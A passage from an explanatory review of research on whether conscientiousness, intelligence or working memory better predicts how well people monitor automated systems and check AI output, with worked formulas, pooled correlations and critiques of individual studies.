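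Perhaps conscientiousness made no clear difference under the light load because the work wasn't dull enough. Engagement fell only slightly in that group, and Lin suggests that the simulation's game-like elements kept people interested. But in Wohleber's session, which was twice as long, engagement fell a lot and conscientiousness still didn't predict performance.

The study by Chiu and colleagues, in which conscientious students were especially likely to override the automation, appears to report this same experiment, because the number of students and the kind of simulation match. The two accounts should therefore count as one piece of evidence.

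Whether conscientious students did better or worse overall depends on the measure. In the abstract, Lin associates conscientiousness with better performance under the heavy load, presumably because conscientious students left fewer images unopened. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Lin says they used the automation poorly. Both descriptions have some basis, but neither accuracy result was significant. The correlation of −0.21 for the tanks is compatible with a true value from about −0.46 to 0.08. The experiment shows that busy conscientious people overrode the software more often, but not that they gave more wrong answers.

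### When overriding a machine makes things worse

Relying less on a machine improves the results only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce. Suppose a machine gives the right answer in a proportion *a* of cases. A supervisor corrects a proportion *h* of its wrong answers, but also changes a proportion *f* of its right answers to wrong ones. The share of final answers that are right is then:

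accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

A supervisor who accepts everything scores *a*. Intervening beats this only if (1 − a)h is larger than af, or in other words:

h / f > a / (1 − a)

If a machine is right 80% of the time, as in Lin's experiment, supervisors improve its accuracy only if they correct its wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which they wrongly change its right ones. That ratio must exceed 19 when the machine is right 95% of the time, and 99 when it is right 99% of the time. Someone who corrects 90% of the errors of a machine that is right 99% of the time will therefore still lower its accuracy if they wrongly change 1% of its right answers.

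The students in Lin's experiment did not reach the required ratio on the tanks. Their average accuracy was 75.7%, lower than that of someone who had opened every image in time and accepted every recommendation. They followed the software on 72.9% of images. If they had answered every image, these two averages would imply that they corrected about 57% of the software's mistakes and overrode about 20% of its right answers, a ratio of about three. This estimate is rough because some students' scores also counted images on which time ran out. But it shows how people who overrode the software more often could have worked harder without being more accurate.

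The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If letting a wrong answer through does much more harm than changing a right one, overriding could be worthwhile at a lower ratio. In the tank task, authorising a strike on an ally would be worse than failing to authorise one on an enemy, so a cautious supervisor might reasonably accept more missed strikes on enemies.

Skill probably matters more than caution in this task. Students with more experience of action video games identified the tanks more accurately (r = 0.37), but they also relied on the software more (r = 0.33), which may be because they were better at seeing when it was right. A conscientious student who couldn't reliably tell the tanks apart had less to gain from re-examining each image.

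Brady and colleagues suggest that conscientious people relied too little on the software because they didn't know what it could do. If so, training might solve the problem. But people who underestimate a machine should also trust it less, and Lin's conscientious students did not report less trust. Across both loads, conscientiousness correlated positively with three ratings of trust, at 0.12 to 0.19, though none of the correlations was significant. Lin's explanation is that conscientious people wanted to take charge themselves when the work became demanding. Telling them how reliable the software is might not change that, but practice in handing work over to it could.

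### When thorough checking catches fewer errors

Conscientious people could also do worse by taking too long. Someone who repeats work that a machine has already done well has less time for the outputs that need attention, so they may catch fewer errors in total even if they never change a right answer to a wrong one.

Suppose software produces 120 outputs an hour, of which 12 are wrong. A full check takes one minute and reveals nine out of ten errors. One supervisor fully checks each output in turn and gets through 60 in the hour. Those 60 contain about six errors, and she catches 5.4 of them on average. The other 60 outputs go through unchecked.

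A second supervisor spends 40 minutes looking at every output for 20 seconds each. He picks out 20 that seem odd, including ten of the 12 wrong ones, and spends the remaining 20 minutes checking those 20 in full. He catches nine errors, far more than the supervisor who took no shortcuts, even though he fully checked only a sixth of the outputs.

The result is different if the software produces only 60 outputs an hour. The first supervisor then has time to check everything, while the second still misses errors that don't look odd at first glance:

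| | 60 outputs an hour, 6 wrong | 120 outputs an hour, 12 wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks each output in full until time runs out | 5.4 caught | 5.4 caught |
| Looks at everything, then checks what seems odd | 4.5 caught | 9 caught |

With these figures, the thorough supervisor does better up to 72 outputs an hour and worse above that. A study that mixed quiet and busy jobs could therefore find no overall correlation between thoroughness and errors caught, even though thoroughness helped in the quiet jobs and hurt in the busy ones.

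The example works only if the second supervisor can see which outputs look odd. If the software's errors looked exactly like its correct answers, he would do no better with a quick look than someone who checked outputs at random. Thoroughness becomes a disadvantage under time pressure only if people also have some clue about where to direct their effort. Some machines provide one by displaying a confidence level for each answer.

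Some indirect evidence supports the idea that careful people struggle when they have too much to do. When Brady and colleagues pooled earlier studies, conscientiousness correlated negatively with multitasking. But Lin's results don't fit the example very well. If conscientious students had spent too long on each image, they should have left more images unopened under the heavy load. In fact, they left fewer. They could have found the time by neglecting the lights, messages and other minor jobs, which Lin left out of the analysis of personality. That would have been sensible, since the instructions gave the images higher priority.

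### Applicants for careers in aviation

Other traits might matter more than conscientiousness in some jobs. Eschen, Keye-Ehing and Gayraud (2016), in *Safety-Critical Personality Aspects in Human-Machine Teams of Aviation*, looked for such traits at the German Aerospace Center. They studied 156 applicants for aviation careers, 101 with Germany's air traffic control company and 55 with Lufthansa. The applicants completed the full 240-item NEO inventory, so the researchers could examine each facet of conscientiousness separately.

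The applicants then managed simplified air traffic in one of two neighbouring sectors, while software managed the other. They had to keep the number of aircraft in each part of their own sector close to a target and make sure the software's sector met its targets too. They could request aircraft exchanges with the software, which also made requests. They also had to watch for "critical" aircraft, which had left their planned paths, and correct their speed or altitude.

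Applicants who scored higher on excitement seeking, a facet of extraversion, were slower to deal with critical aircraft (r = 0.18) and strayed further from the targets in their own sector (r = 0.25) and in the software's (r = 0.28). The applicants also played a separate computer game in which they earned points by inflating a balloon and lost them if it burst before they collected. Those who took more risks in the game also strayed further from the targets in their own sector (r = 0.27).

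Eschen and colleagues conclude that people who are spontaneous and seek excitement may be a safety risk in this kind of work. They also name vulnerability to stress as a risk, citing correlations of 0.19 with slow responses and −0.16 with accepting the software's requests. But their appendix lists those figures under a different facet, angry hostility, and lists correlations of only 0.10 and −0.05 for vulnerability.

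Conscientiousness had almost no relationship with any of the six measures. The correlations ran from −0.08 to 0.06 for conscientiousness and from −0.05 to 0.11 for self-discipline. The correlation between conscientiousness and slowness to deal with critical aircraft, measured in 154 people, was −0.05, with a plausible range of about −0.21 to 0.11. That makes an effect as large as the one among airport screeners unlikely, at least on this measure. The researchers had data on the traffic targets from only 69 people, because they had to change the software partway through the study, so a modest effect there remains possible.

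Dutifulness was the one facet that stood out. More dutiful applicants made more requests to the software (r = 0.25), and the software's sector tended to stay closer to its targets when they were in charge, though not significantly (r = −0.21). This could mean that dutiful people take more responsibility for a machine's share of the work. That attitude might lead someone to override the software in Lin's experiment but to cooperate with it here, where the software needed aircraft from the neighbouring sector.

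These correlations are weak evidence, including the ones for excitement seeking. The appendix lists 60 questionnaire scores and six measures of performance, which makes 360 correlations. About 18 should reach significance by chance even if personality has no effect, and only 14 did. Eschen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results could be due to chance. The evidence for excitement seeking is somewhat stronger than the rest because it predicted worse performance on three measures, and the balloon game results point the same way. But both measures of how far traffic strayed from the targets came from the same 69 people, so they are not independent.

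The simulation was also poorly suited to showing the benefits of careful monitoring. Of the 156 applicants, 143 got the best possible score for handling critical aircraft correctly, so the researchers had to drop that score from their analysis. With so many top scores, any advantage that self-discipline gives in noticing a problem could hardly have shown up. The software's requests were also always helpful, so applicants never had to tell good advice from bad.

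## Does personality predict monitoring better than intelligence or memory?

Most studies of monitoring have measured personality or ability, but not both. Airport screeners' conscientiousness correlated at −0.25 with missed targets, and the working memory of Leidheiser's older participants correlated at up to 0.43 with correct choices. The two tasks differed too much for these figures to show which predictor is better. A fair comparison has to pool the results of many studies or measure both predictors in the same people. Researchers have done both, and ability is usually the better predictor.

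### Who says that personality matters more?

The economist James Heckman and his colleagues have argued that personality generally predicts important life outcomes better than IQ does, though other researchers dispute this. Even if Heckman's group is right, this is weak evidence about monitoring, because a person's income or health reflects decades of choices, while catching a machine's error can depend on a few seconds.

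Researchers who study monitoring rarely make claims as strong as Heckman's. The closest may come from a 1995 study of pilots, in which conscientiousness was the strongest predictor of performance. Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues (2009) cite the study in *The predictive qualities of operator characteristics for process control performance* to support testing personality, but they don't say whether conscientiousness predicted performance better than ability tests or only better than other personality traits.

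Several of the most encouraging results for personality come from studies that didn't test intelligence or working memory. The airport study is one, and Lufi and Haimov's study of 44 people aged 65 to 75 is another. In the latter, the Big Five together explained 42% of the variance in attention scores on the sums and 48% in concentration on the letters. With so few participants, five sets of random numbers would explain about 12% on average. The usual adjustment for this lowers the figures to 34% and 41%, which are still very high for personality. But an ability test might have explained just as much of the variance, or even the same part of it.

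### Pooled results from many studies

Brady and colleagues searched for studies that related people's characteristics to their performance on three kinds of task: monitoring (such as vigilance tests), work with help from automation, and multitasking. They averaged the correlations, giving more weight to larger samples. For work with automation, they checked that participants really had automated help, and excluded studies in which people simply steered a drone by remote control. These are their main results:

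| Average correlation with performance | Monitoring | Work with automation | Multitasking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.40 | no studies found | 0.42 |
| Working memory | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Spatial ability | – | 0.52 | – |
| Attention control (self-rated) | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.19 | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| Neuroticism | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| Extraversion | −0.15 | about 0 | – |
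| Task-focused coping | 0.34 | – | – |

Conscientiousness predicted monitoring better than the other Big Five traits, but its correlation with monitoring was about half that of fluid intelligence. Fluid intelligence shared 16% of its variance with monitoring, working memory about 10%, and conscientiousness less than 4%. Task-focused coping predicted monitoring slightly better than working memory did, but people usually report their coping after the task.

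Ability was also the more consistent predictor. People with better working memory did better on all three kinds of task, whereas conscientious people did slightly worse at multitasking. The correlation between conscientiousness and multitasking is tiny, but it was negative in every study Brady and colleagues found. Many monitoring jobs involve doing several things at once, so an employer couldn't assume that the 0.19 correlation for monitoring would apply to them.

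The ranking is less certain for work with automation. The 95% interval for conscientiousness runs from 0.08 to 0.42, which almost reaches the estimate for working memory, and that estimate is also uncertain. Brady and colleagues stress that very few studies have related the Big Five to performance with automation, and they offer these figures as a guide for future research. They found no usable studies of general mental ability or fluid intelligence in work with automation, so they couldn't test whether intelligence predicts performance better than personality does. The estimate for spatial ability may be high partly because many of the simulations researchers use involve maps and images.

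The pooled correlations for personality could be too high. Many experiments on automation include a personality questionnaire as a secondary measure, and researchers are more likely to report a trait's correlation when it is significant. Brady and colleagues wrote to researchers and obtained some unreported correlations, which should have reduced this problem but not removed it.

The correlations between ability and monitoring could be lower in these studies than in the general population. Many participants in this research are university students, whose intelligence varies less than other people's because universities select for it, and any predictor has a weaker correlation in a group that differs little on it.

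The paper also contains some apparent errors. Its section on monitoring labels the correlations for fluid intelligence, working memory and attention control as correlations with "multitasking", but its section on multitasking gives different figures for all three. It reports that people who are prone to boredom performed better with automation (r = 0.31), then explains the result as if they had performed worse. It also cites Lin as finding that conscientious people missed more tasks under a heavy load, but Lin's correlations show that they left fewer images unopened. These errors don't change the ranking of ability and personality, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

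### Studies that measured both in the same people

In the letter-pair and battlefield experiments by Gerald Matthews and his collaborators, ability predicted detection better than personality did.

Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, studied a task with rarer targets. In their study, 141 students looked for a T among 24 shapes on each of 270 displays, 27 of which contained one. In a separate block, half of the displays contained a T. The students found 58% of the Ts when they were common but 40% when they were rare. They also took several tests of ability and a 20-question Big Five questionnaire. In the working memory test, they saw four to eight coloured squares for a tenth of a second. About a second later, they had to judge whether a single square was the same colour as the one that had been in its place.

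Accuracy on the rare targets correlated at 0.29 with visual working memory and at −0.04 with conscientiousness. Even ignoring the minus sign, a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.03). When Peltier and Becker combined their measures, the ability tests and performance on the common targets together accounted for 50% of the variance. Adding all five personality traits raised this to 52%, not quite a significant improvement (p = 0.07).

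Performance on the common targets accounted for most of the 50% of variance explained. Its correlation with performance on the rare targets was 0.67, which is about 45% of the variance. The study is therefore better evidence for giving people a sample of the job than for testing their memory, although the memory test did improve the prediction somewhat. Introverts did better, and extraversion was a significant predictor in the final model (p = 0.009). That p-value is too low, because Peltier and Becker chose extraversion for the model after it had come closest to significance among the five traits.

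The result for conscientiousness conflicts with the airport study, where conscientious screeners missed fewer Ts. Conscientiousness also correlated at −0.04 with accuracy in Peltier and Becker's block where half the displays contained a T, so the rarity of the targets doesn't explain the conflict. The airport study used a longer questionnaire and tested professionals, who may approach a search task differently from students earning course credit.

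Uttl, White and colleagues (2013), in *Prospective Memory, Personality, and Individual Differences*, tested whether people would notice a target while doing something else. They told 378 students to circle a particular word, such as "close", if they came across it at any point. The word then appeared in increasingly large type on 11 pages of a long Big Five questionnaire, and students scored higher the sooner they noticed it. Later the students repeated the task with a different word and a second Big Five questionnaire.

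Only 95 of the students were in what Uttl and colleagues call the vigilance condition, where the word started appearing almost as soon as they had received the instructions. Their results differ from Peltier and Becker's in a way that is awkward for anyone who wants to select people by personality:

| Correlation with performance | Finding rare Ts (141 students) | Noticing a target word (95 students) |
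| --- | --- | --- |
| Visual working memory | 0.29 | – |
| Vocabulary (three tests) | – | 0.26 to 0.36 |
| Memory for a list of words | – | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.04 | 0.12 |
| Extraversion | −0.12 | 0.27 |
| Openness | −0.19 | 0.23 |
| Agreeableness | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Neuroticism | −0.02 | −0.06 |

Extraverted and open students did better at noticing words in one study but tended to do worse at finding Ts in the other, and the differences are too large to attribute to chance. Peltier and Becker mention a theory that introverts have a higher base level of arousal and that this helps them with monotonous work. Uttl and colleagues suggest that extraverted and open people engage more with unfamiliar tasks. Both explanations are plausible, but the two papers don't give employers a clear reason to prefer introverts or extraverts.

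Ability also predicted performance better than conscientiousness in Uttl and colleagues' experiment, but the difference between the best vocabulary test (0.36) and conscientiousness (0.12) was just short of significance (p ≈ 0.06). Extraversion predicted performance about as well as vocabulary did, and better than memory for a list of words. In that sense, personality could be said to have predicted performance better than memory, but memorising a list is different from working memory, and conscientiousness didn't predict performance better than list memory did. The vocabulary tests may have had an advantage because people who know a lot of words probably read well, and the task was to notice a word while reading. More than half of the students spotted the target word the first time it appeared, so the scoring did little to distinguish between the better performers.

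The other 283 students had to wait for the word to first appear, some of them through about 15 minutes of the questionnaire. Uttl and colleagues treat this as a test of remembering an intention, but in some ways it is closer to supervising a reliable machine, where nothing goes wrong for a while and it is easy to forget that something might. Vocabulary still predicted who noticed the word (0.17 to 0.23), but no personality trait did. The correlation for conscientiousness was 0.01, with a plausible range of about −0.11 to 0.13.

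Burkolter and colleagues' own experiment had the most realistic task but the fewest people. They trained 39 young operators from Swiss chemical companies to supervise a simulation of a spacecraft's automated life-support system. A week later, the operators had to keep oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits for 70 minutes, and diagnose and repair eight faults. Before the training, they took a 12-minute ability test and rated how well 24 adjectives described them.

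Operators with higher ability scores controlled the system better but weren't better at diagnosing faults. Burkolter and colleagues also measured cognitive flexibility, a preference for handling complex problems without fixed rules. Less flexible operators were best at controlling the system, and more flexible ones were best at diagnosis. The researchers recommend giving more weight to cognitive ability and flexibility in hiring, and they make no such recommendation for personality. But a study with so few operators would usually fail to detect a correlation of 0.19 for conscientiousness.

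### What people do and what they report

Some of the evidence for conscientiousness weakens when researchers measure attention directly instead of asking people about it. *A Nomothetic Span Approach to the Construct Validation of Sustained Attention Consistency* reanalyses data from people who did attention tasks and reported how often their minds wandered. In one of its two datasets, conscientious people reported less mind-wandering, but conscientiousness was unrelated to a general measure of sustained attention based on what these reports had in common with how steadily people performed. Neuroticism was modestly related to both, so its link with poor attention is harder to attribute to how people describe themselves.

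Uttl and colleagues found a similar pattern in their review of research on remembering to do things. In an earlier study of 240 students, conscientiousness correlated at −0.25 to −0.50 with eight self-reported measures of forgetting, but only at 0.12 and 0.13 with actually remembering. Conscientious people may well forget less in everyday life, but their answers could also reflect a tendency to think of themselves as reliable. A review that mixed self-reports with measured performance would make personality look like a much better predictor of performance than it is.

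### Do short questionnaires hide the effect of personality?

Brady and colleagues think that personality could matter more than existing studies suggest, because many studies of automation use very short questionnaires. One questionnaire has only ten questions for all five traits, which leaves two for conscientiousness, too few to measure it very precisely.

If researchers know how reliable their measures are, they can estimate what the correlation would be without random error:

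corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the performance measure)

If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.60 and the performance measure has a reliability of 0.80, correcting for measurement error raises the pooled correlation between conscientiousness and monitoring from 0.19 to 0.19 / √(0.60 × 0.80), or 0.27.

That is a substantial increase, but it would be unfair to compare the corrected 0.27 with the uncorrected 0.40 for fluid intelligence, because ability tests contain random error too. *Is There Evidence for Intelligence-by-Conscientiousness Interaction in the Prediction of Change*, a study of schoolchildren, gives realistic reliability figures for both kinds of measure, with 0.54 for its three-question conscientiousness scale and 0.72 for its reasoning test. With those values, and 0.80 for performance as before, the correction would raise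 the correlation from 0.19 to 0.29 for conscientiousness and from 0.40 to 0.53 for fluid intelligence, which would still be the much stronger predictor.

Unreliable questionnaires could explain the whole gap between conscientiousness and fluid intelligence only if their reliability were (0.19 / 0.40)², or about 23%, of the reasoning test's. The two traits would then have the same corrected correlation with performance. The reliability of the performance measure doesn't change this result, because it affects both correlations equally. If the reasoning test had a reliability of 0.72, the questionnaire's would have to be about 0.16, and even three-question scales are much more reliable than that.

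Uttl and colleagues' experiment tests the defence more directly, because their students filled in 240-item and 300-item questionnaires. In the vigilance condition, the conscientiousness scale from the 240-item questionnaire had a reliability of 0.93, so its scores contained almost no random error. Conscientiousness still correlated at only 0.12 with noticing the target word. Allowing for the lower reliability of the performance score (0.60) raises this correlation to 0.16, while the correlation for the best vocabulary test rises from 0.36 to 0.51.

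The formula also can't correct for consistent errors in a questionnaire. If some careless people believe they are careful, they will give the same misleading answers every time, and the questionnaire will appear reliable. Ratings from colleagues might help, but more questions of the same kind would not.

A better argument for personality as a predictor is that laboratory tasks give conscientious people little chance to use their usual methods. Uttl and colleagues point out that in everyday life these people can write notes or set reminders. Similarly, a conscientious operator on a quiet shift could set an alarm to check the display every ten minutes, or leave their phone in a locker. In most experiments, researchers decide in advance when participants have to look and what they can have with them.

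The evidence is mixed on whether conscientiousness predicts remembering to do things better in daily life than in the laboratory. Uttl and colleagues' review includes a study of 141 adults in which conscientiousness correlated at 0.21 with remembering to make a phone call in daily life, but at only 0.07 and 0.00 with two laboratory tasks. In the study of 240 students, however, the correlation was no higher in daily life (0.12) than in the laboratory (0.13).

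### What conscientiousness adds to an ability test

Even a weak predictor can be useful if it measures something that a stronger one leaves out. An employer who already tests reasoning would want to know how much better the prediction becomes with a personality questionnaire. The multiple correlation, R, describes how well two measures predict performance when combined in the best way. If r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with performance, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other, then:

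R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

When the two measures are unrelated, r₁₂ is zero and R is √(r₁² + r₂²). With Brady and colleagues' figures for monitoring, adding conscientiousness to a test of fluid intelligence would raise R from 0.40 to √(0.40² + 0.19²), or 0.44.

Working memory predicts monitoring better than conscientiousness does, but it would probably add less, because people who reason well also tend to have good working memory. If the two abilities correlate at 0.60, a working memory test would tell the employer little that the reasoning test hadn't already:

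| | Correlation with monitoring | Assumed correlation with fluid intelligence | R when combined with fluid intelligence | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid intelligence alone | 0.40 | – | 0.40 | 16.0% |
| Adding working memory | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 16.8% |
| Adding conscientiousness | 0.19 | 0 | 0.44 | 19.6% |

So conscientiousness could be a worse predictor than working memory but a better test to add to an intelligence test. This depends on conscientiousness being nearly unrelated to intelligence, as it was among Uttl and colleagues' 283 students (correlations of 0.04 to 0.09 with vocabulary). But in one experiment in *The relations between personality, components of executive functions, and intelligence*, more conscientious people scored higher on an intelligence test once the researchers controlled for the other four personality traits. The relationship accounted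 for 8% of the variance in intelligence, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28. If that were typical, adding conscientiousness would raise R only to 0.41, no more than adding working memory would.

The increase to 0.44 also depends on the pooled correlation of 0.19 being right. Personality has been a weaker predictor in studies that measured it together with ability. In Peltier and Becker's experiment, all five traits together added about two percentage points of explained variance, and hardly any of that could have come from conscientiousness. In the battlefield simulation, personality was unrelated to performance.

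### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would give the same people good tests of personality, intelligence and memory, then have them supervise a machine that rarely fails. It would need many more people than most experiments on automation have had. *How personality, intelligence, and working memory predict situation awareness and flight performance* reports on 43 pilots who took tests of all three and then flew a 15-minute simulated flight. If performance truly correlated 0.40 with intelligence and 0.19 with conscientiousness, and the two traits were unrelated, a study of that size would have about a 17% chance of finding a significant difference between the correlations. It would need about 300 people to have an 80% chance.

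The study would also have to run for weeks to measure typical rather than maximum performance and to include enough failures, since a machine that is supposed to be reliable can't fail many times in a single session. Suppose people's true detection rates average 70%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A score based on five failures would then have a reliability of only about 0.38, compared with 0.71 for a score based on 20. At one failure an hour, each person would have to work for 20 hours to encounter 20 failures, preferably in ordinary shifts with flat pay and no prize for the best performer.

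Researchers would need to record both how often people checked the machine, for example with eye tracking, and how many failures they caught. If conscientiousness predicted checking in the final week better than reasoning ability did, its defenders would be right about an important part of the job, even if reasoning ability still predicted how many failures people caught. If conscientiousness predicted neither checking nor failures caught, even when the study used a long questionnaire and a job dull enough to test self-discipline, its defenders would have few arguments left.

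Such a study would take about 6,000 hours of participants' time, which may be why nobody has done it. Armed forces and air traffic control organisations could run a similar study with much less extra time, since they already test applicants' abilities and their staff already supervise automated systems. They could add a full personality questionnaire at entry and occasional simulated failures during training shifts.

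## Do conscientious people check AI output more carefully?

Someone reviewing an AI-written report can take a break halfway through without missing anything. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) call this asynchronous oversight in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. The Tempe operator's job was synchronous, since she had to watch the system while it ran and be ready to step in immediately. Reviewing text or code should depend less on unbroken attention than the tasks in most vigilance experiments do. But reviewers have to decide for themselves how closely to look, and conscientiousness could affect that decision too.

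### How checking AI output differs from watching a display

A false statement can look just like a true one, unlike a double step on Mackworth's clock, which looked different from a single step. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often give fluent and convincing answers even when they are wrong (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). One question in an experiment from *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) was which non-primate animals first showed that they could recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot told some participants that the answer was Asian elephants, which sounds as believable as the correct answer, bottlenose dolphins.

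Finding an error may also take knowledge of the subject. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that carried out programming tasks largely on their own. Some tasks contained a "silent" defect instead of a blatant one. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Those who rated themselves more proficient at programming in Python oversaw the agents more effectively, but those with more experience of using AI agents did no better than others.

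Reviewers can also choose how much to verify. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by regrading every test and comparing their grades with the AI's. They then proposed concentrating on tests where they expected the AI to do worse, such as those with no points, full points or unusual answers. A conscientious person might do either, and which one catches more errors depends partly on how much time they have.

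A simple formula shows when extra checking pays off. Suppose a reviewer checks a proportion *c* of outputs. A check reveals an error with probability *k*, and the reviewer notices an error without checking with probability *g*. The share of errors caught is then:

errors caught = ck + (1 − c)g

If two reviewers are equally skilled but one checks more often, the difference in the share of errors they catch is the difference in how often they check multiplied by (k − g). Here are two kinds of error, with made-up figures:

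| | Invented reference | Flaw in a technical argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a check reveals the error | 95% | 30% |
| Chance of noticing it without a check | 5% | 5% |
| Share caught by a reviewer who checks 80% of outputs | 77% | 25% |
| Share caught by a reviewer who checks 40% of outputs | 41% | 15% |

Checking twice as often catches 36 percentage points more of the invented references but only 10 points more of the flawed arguments. Anyone who looks up an invented reference will find that it doesn't exist, but a reviewer who doesn't understand an argument can reread it several times and still miss the flaw. So even if conscientious people check far more often, they may catch only slightly more of the errors that take expertise to find.

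Some of the earlier findings should apply to AI output better than others. The airport screeners could look at a display for up to 30 seconds, much as a reviewer can keep reading, so conscientious reviewers may also miss fewer errors they would recognise on sight. Leidheiser's simulation is closer to checking AI output, because participants could accept a table of distances or check it against a map. Working memory hardly predicted who would accept the table's errors. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, people who were better at judging aircraft conflicts by eye handled the software's failures better, and subject knowledge probably helps in the same way when people check code or a legal summary. The vigilance decrement is less relevant to work that people can pause.

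### The argument for conscientious overseers

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that conscientious people will make better overseers of AI. They argue that an overseer is effective only if they meet four conditions:

- causal power, or being able to change what the system does or the effects it has
- epistemic access, or knowing enough about the situation to see what to do and when
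- self-control, or being able to decide on an action and follow through with it
- fitting intentions, or wanting to do the job properly

They suggest that highly conscientious people will "arguably" have more self-control, stay better informed and be more motivated to do the job well. They don't connect the trait to causal power, presumably because being careful doesn't help someone stop a system when the stop button is broken.

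Sterz and colleagues offer no data for this argument. It's most convincing for self-control and intentions, because self-discipline and dutifulness are part of the definition of conscientiousness. The claim about epistemic access needs more support. A conscientious reviewer may read the documentation and keep up with what the system is doing, but still not know enough chemistry to spot a mistake in a synthesis. Sterz and colleagues allow for this by listing domain expertise as a separate factor.

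Their example of lost self-control is an imagined job overseeing self-driving vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person can't help letting their mind wander. They say the oversight would then become ineffective. If no normal person could stay focused in that job, a more conscientious overseer may do little better.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, put more emphasis on what overseers have to achieve. The least demanding aim is for a person to take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. A more demanding aim is to detect its errors and decide whether to override it. The most demanding is for the person and the AI to do better together than either would alone, which requires the person to correct wrong outputs and leave good ones unchanged. In signal detection terms, this last aim requires many hits and few false alarms. A conscientious reviewer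 who rewrites sound answers would fall short of it, even if they caught every error.

Gaube and colleagues consider knowledge, skills, motivation and behaviour important in an individual overseer, and they want these to suit the oversight task. For example, a system's developers might watch its technical performance while doctors judge its diagnoses. Conscientiousness could plausibly affect motivation and behaviour in both jobs, but it wouldn't qualify a developer to judge diagnoses. The two papers share two authors, Markus Langer and Kevin Baum, so they aren't fully independent views of what makes a good overseer.

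### Personality and reliance on AI advice

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) came close to testing whether conscientious people are less likely to accept an AI's mistakes. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by applying logical rules to each alien's symptoms. Most had help from an AI that recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20%. The rules were on the screen, so anyone willing to work through them could check a recommendation without special knowledge.

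The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that matched the participant's answer. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked on the puzzles for 20 minutes. Among those who saw the recommendation from the start, over-reliance was 41% without time pressure and 59% with timers on the screen.

People were fairly consistent in how much they over-relied on the AI. The researchers divided participants into a more reliant half and a less reliant half, and could predict someone's group in the last ten minutes from their group in the first ten. Their statistics imply that slightly more than two-thirds of people were in the same group both times, compared with 50% by chance. Swaroop and colleagues interpret this as a sign of an underlying trait. But skill at the puzzles could produce the same pattern, because someone who often gets the rules wrong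 will sometimes reach the AI's wrong answer independently. The form of help may also explain some of the consistency, if the researchers didn't account for it when grouping people. Most people had the same form of help throughout, and those who had to answer before seeing the recommendation tended to over-rely less.

None of the Big Five personality traits significantly predicted over-reliance. Neuroticism came close to significance, with less neurotic people tending to over-rely more, but conscientiousness did not. The paper's figures for these results are unreliable. It reports a correlation of −0.28 for neuroticism with a p-value of 0.07, but a correlation that large in a sample of that size should have a p-value of about 0.001.

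The study could also have missed an effect of conscientiousness because it measured the trait with only two questions. Suppose the true correlation between conscientiousness and over-reliance is −0.25. If the two questions had a reliability of 0.5 and the over-reliance measure had a reliability of 0.7, as its stability roughly implies, the observed correlation would be −0.25 × √(0.5 × 0.7), or about −0.15. With about 136 people in each analysis, the study would have had about a 40% chance of detecting it. Swaroop and colleagues say they can't be confident that there is no relationship.

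Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, studied belief in AI rather than reliance on it. In this experiment, 238 people played a simulated investment game and then read fictitious predictions about their future investment behaviour, supposedly from an AI, astrology or a personality test. Conscientiousness was one of the characteristics that significantly predicted how valid, reliable, useful and personal participants rated the predictions. Participants had no way to check whether a prediction about their own future was true, so the experiment couldn't show whether conscientious people check more.

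Whether people believe AI output is a poor measure of whether they check it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review that treats scepticism, verification and reliance separately, describes an experiment in which a warning reduced people's general trust in AI as a source of information but not the influence of specific pieces of AI misinformation on their reasoning.

More recent research on personality and AI tools has still mostly measured opinions. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants*, reviewed 12 studies of personality and views of tools based on large language models. The results for conscientiousness were mixed. In two studies, conscientious people found the tools more useful and easier to use, but in two others they used them less. In a fifth, trust in AI was more strongly associated with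 the intention to adopt it among conscientious people. Four others found no association. None of the 12 studies was about software developers, so Wittig and colleagues surveyed 29 developers at three companies, 11 of whom responded again a year later. Conscientiousness didn't significantly predict any of eight scores for their expectations and experiences of AI assistants, though the sample was so small that only a very strong relationship would have been detectable.

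If conscientious people do use AI less, studies of regular users could be misleading about who checks its output, because the most conscientious people might contribute few of the outputs studied. Avoiding AI also doesn't necessarily mean worrying about its accuracy. A student who avoids it because it seems close to cheating might check its output no more than anyone else when a job requires its use.

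Wittig and colleagues looked only for studies of how people perceive AI tools, so they may have missed research on checking. Even so, studies from 2025 and 2026 that compare Big Five scores with observed checking are hard to find, whether people are verifying a chatbot's answers, reviewing AI-written code or approving an agent's actions. The best recent evidence comes from experiments that recorded what people did but measured characteristics other than conscientiousness.

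### What people do when they are free to check

Yazan and colleagues observed checking directly. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot's answer to each, half of which were wrong. Participants could search the web using a button next to the chatbot or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

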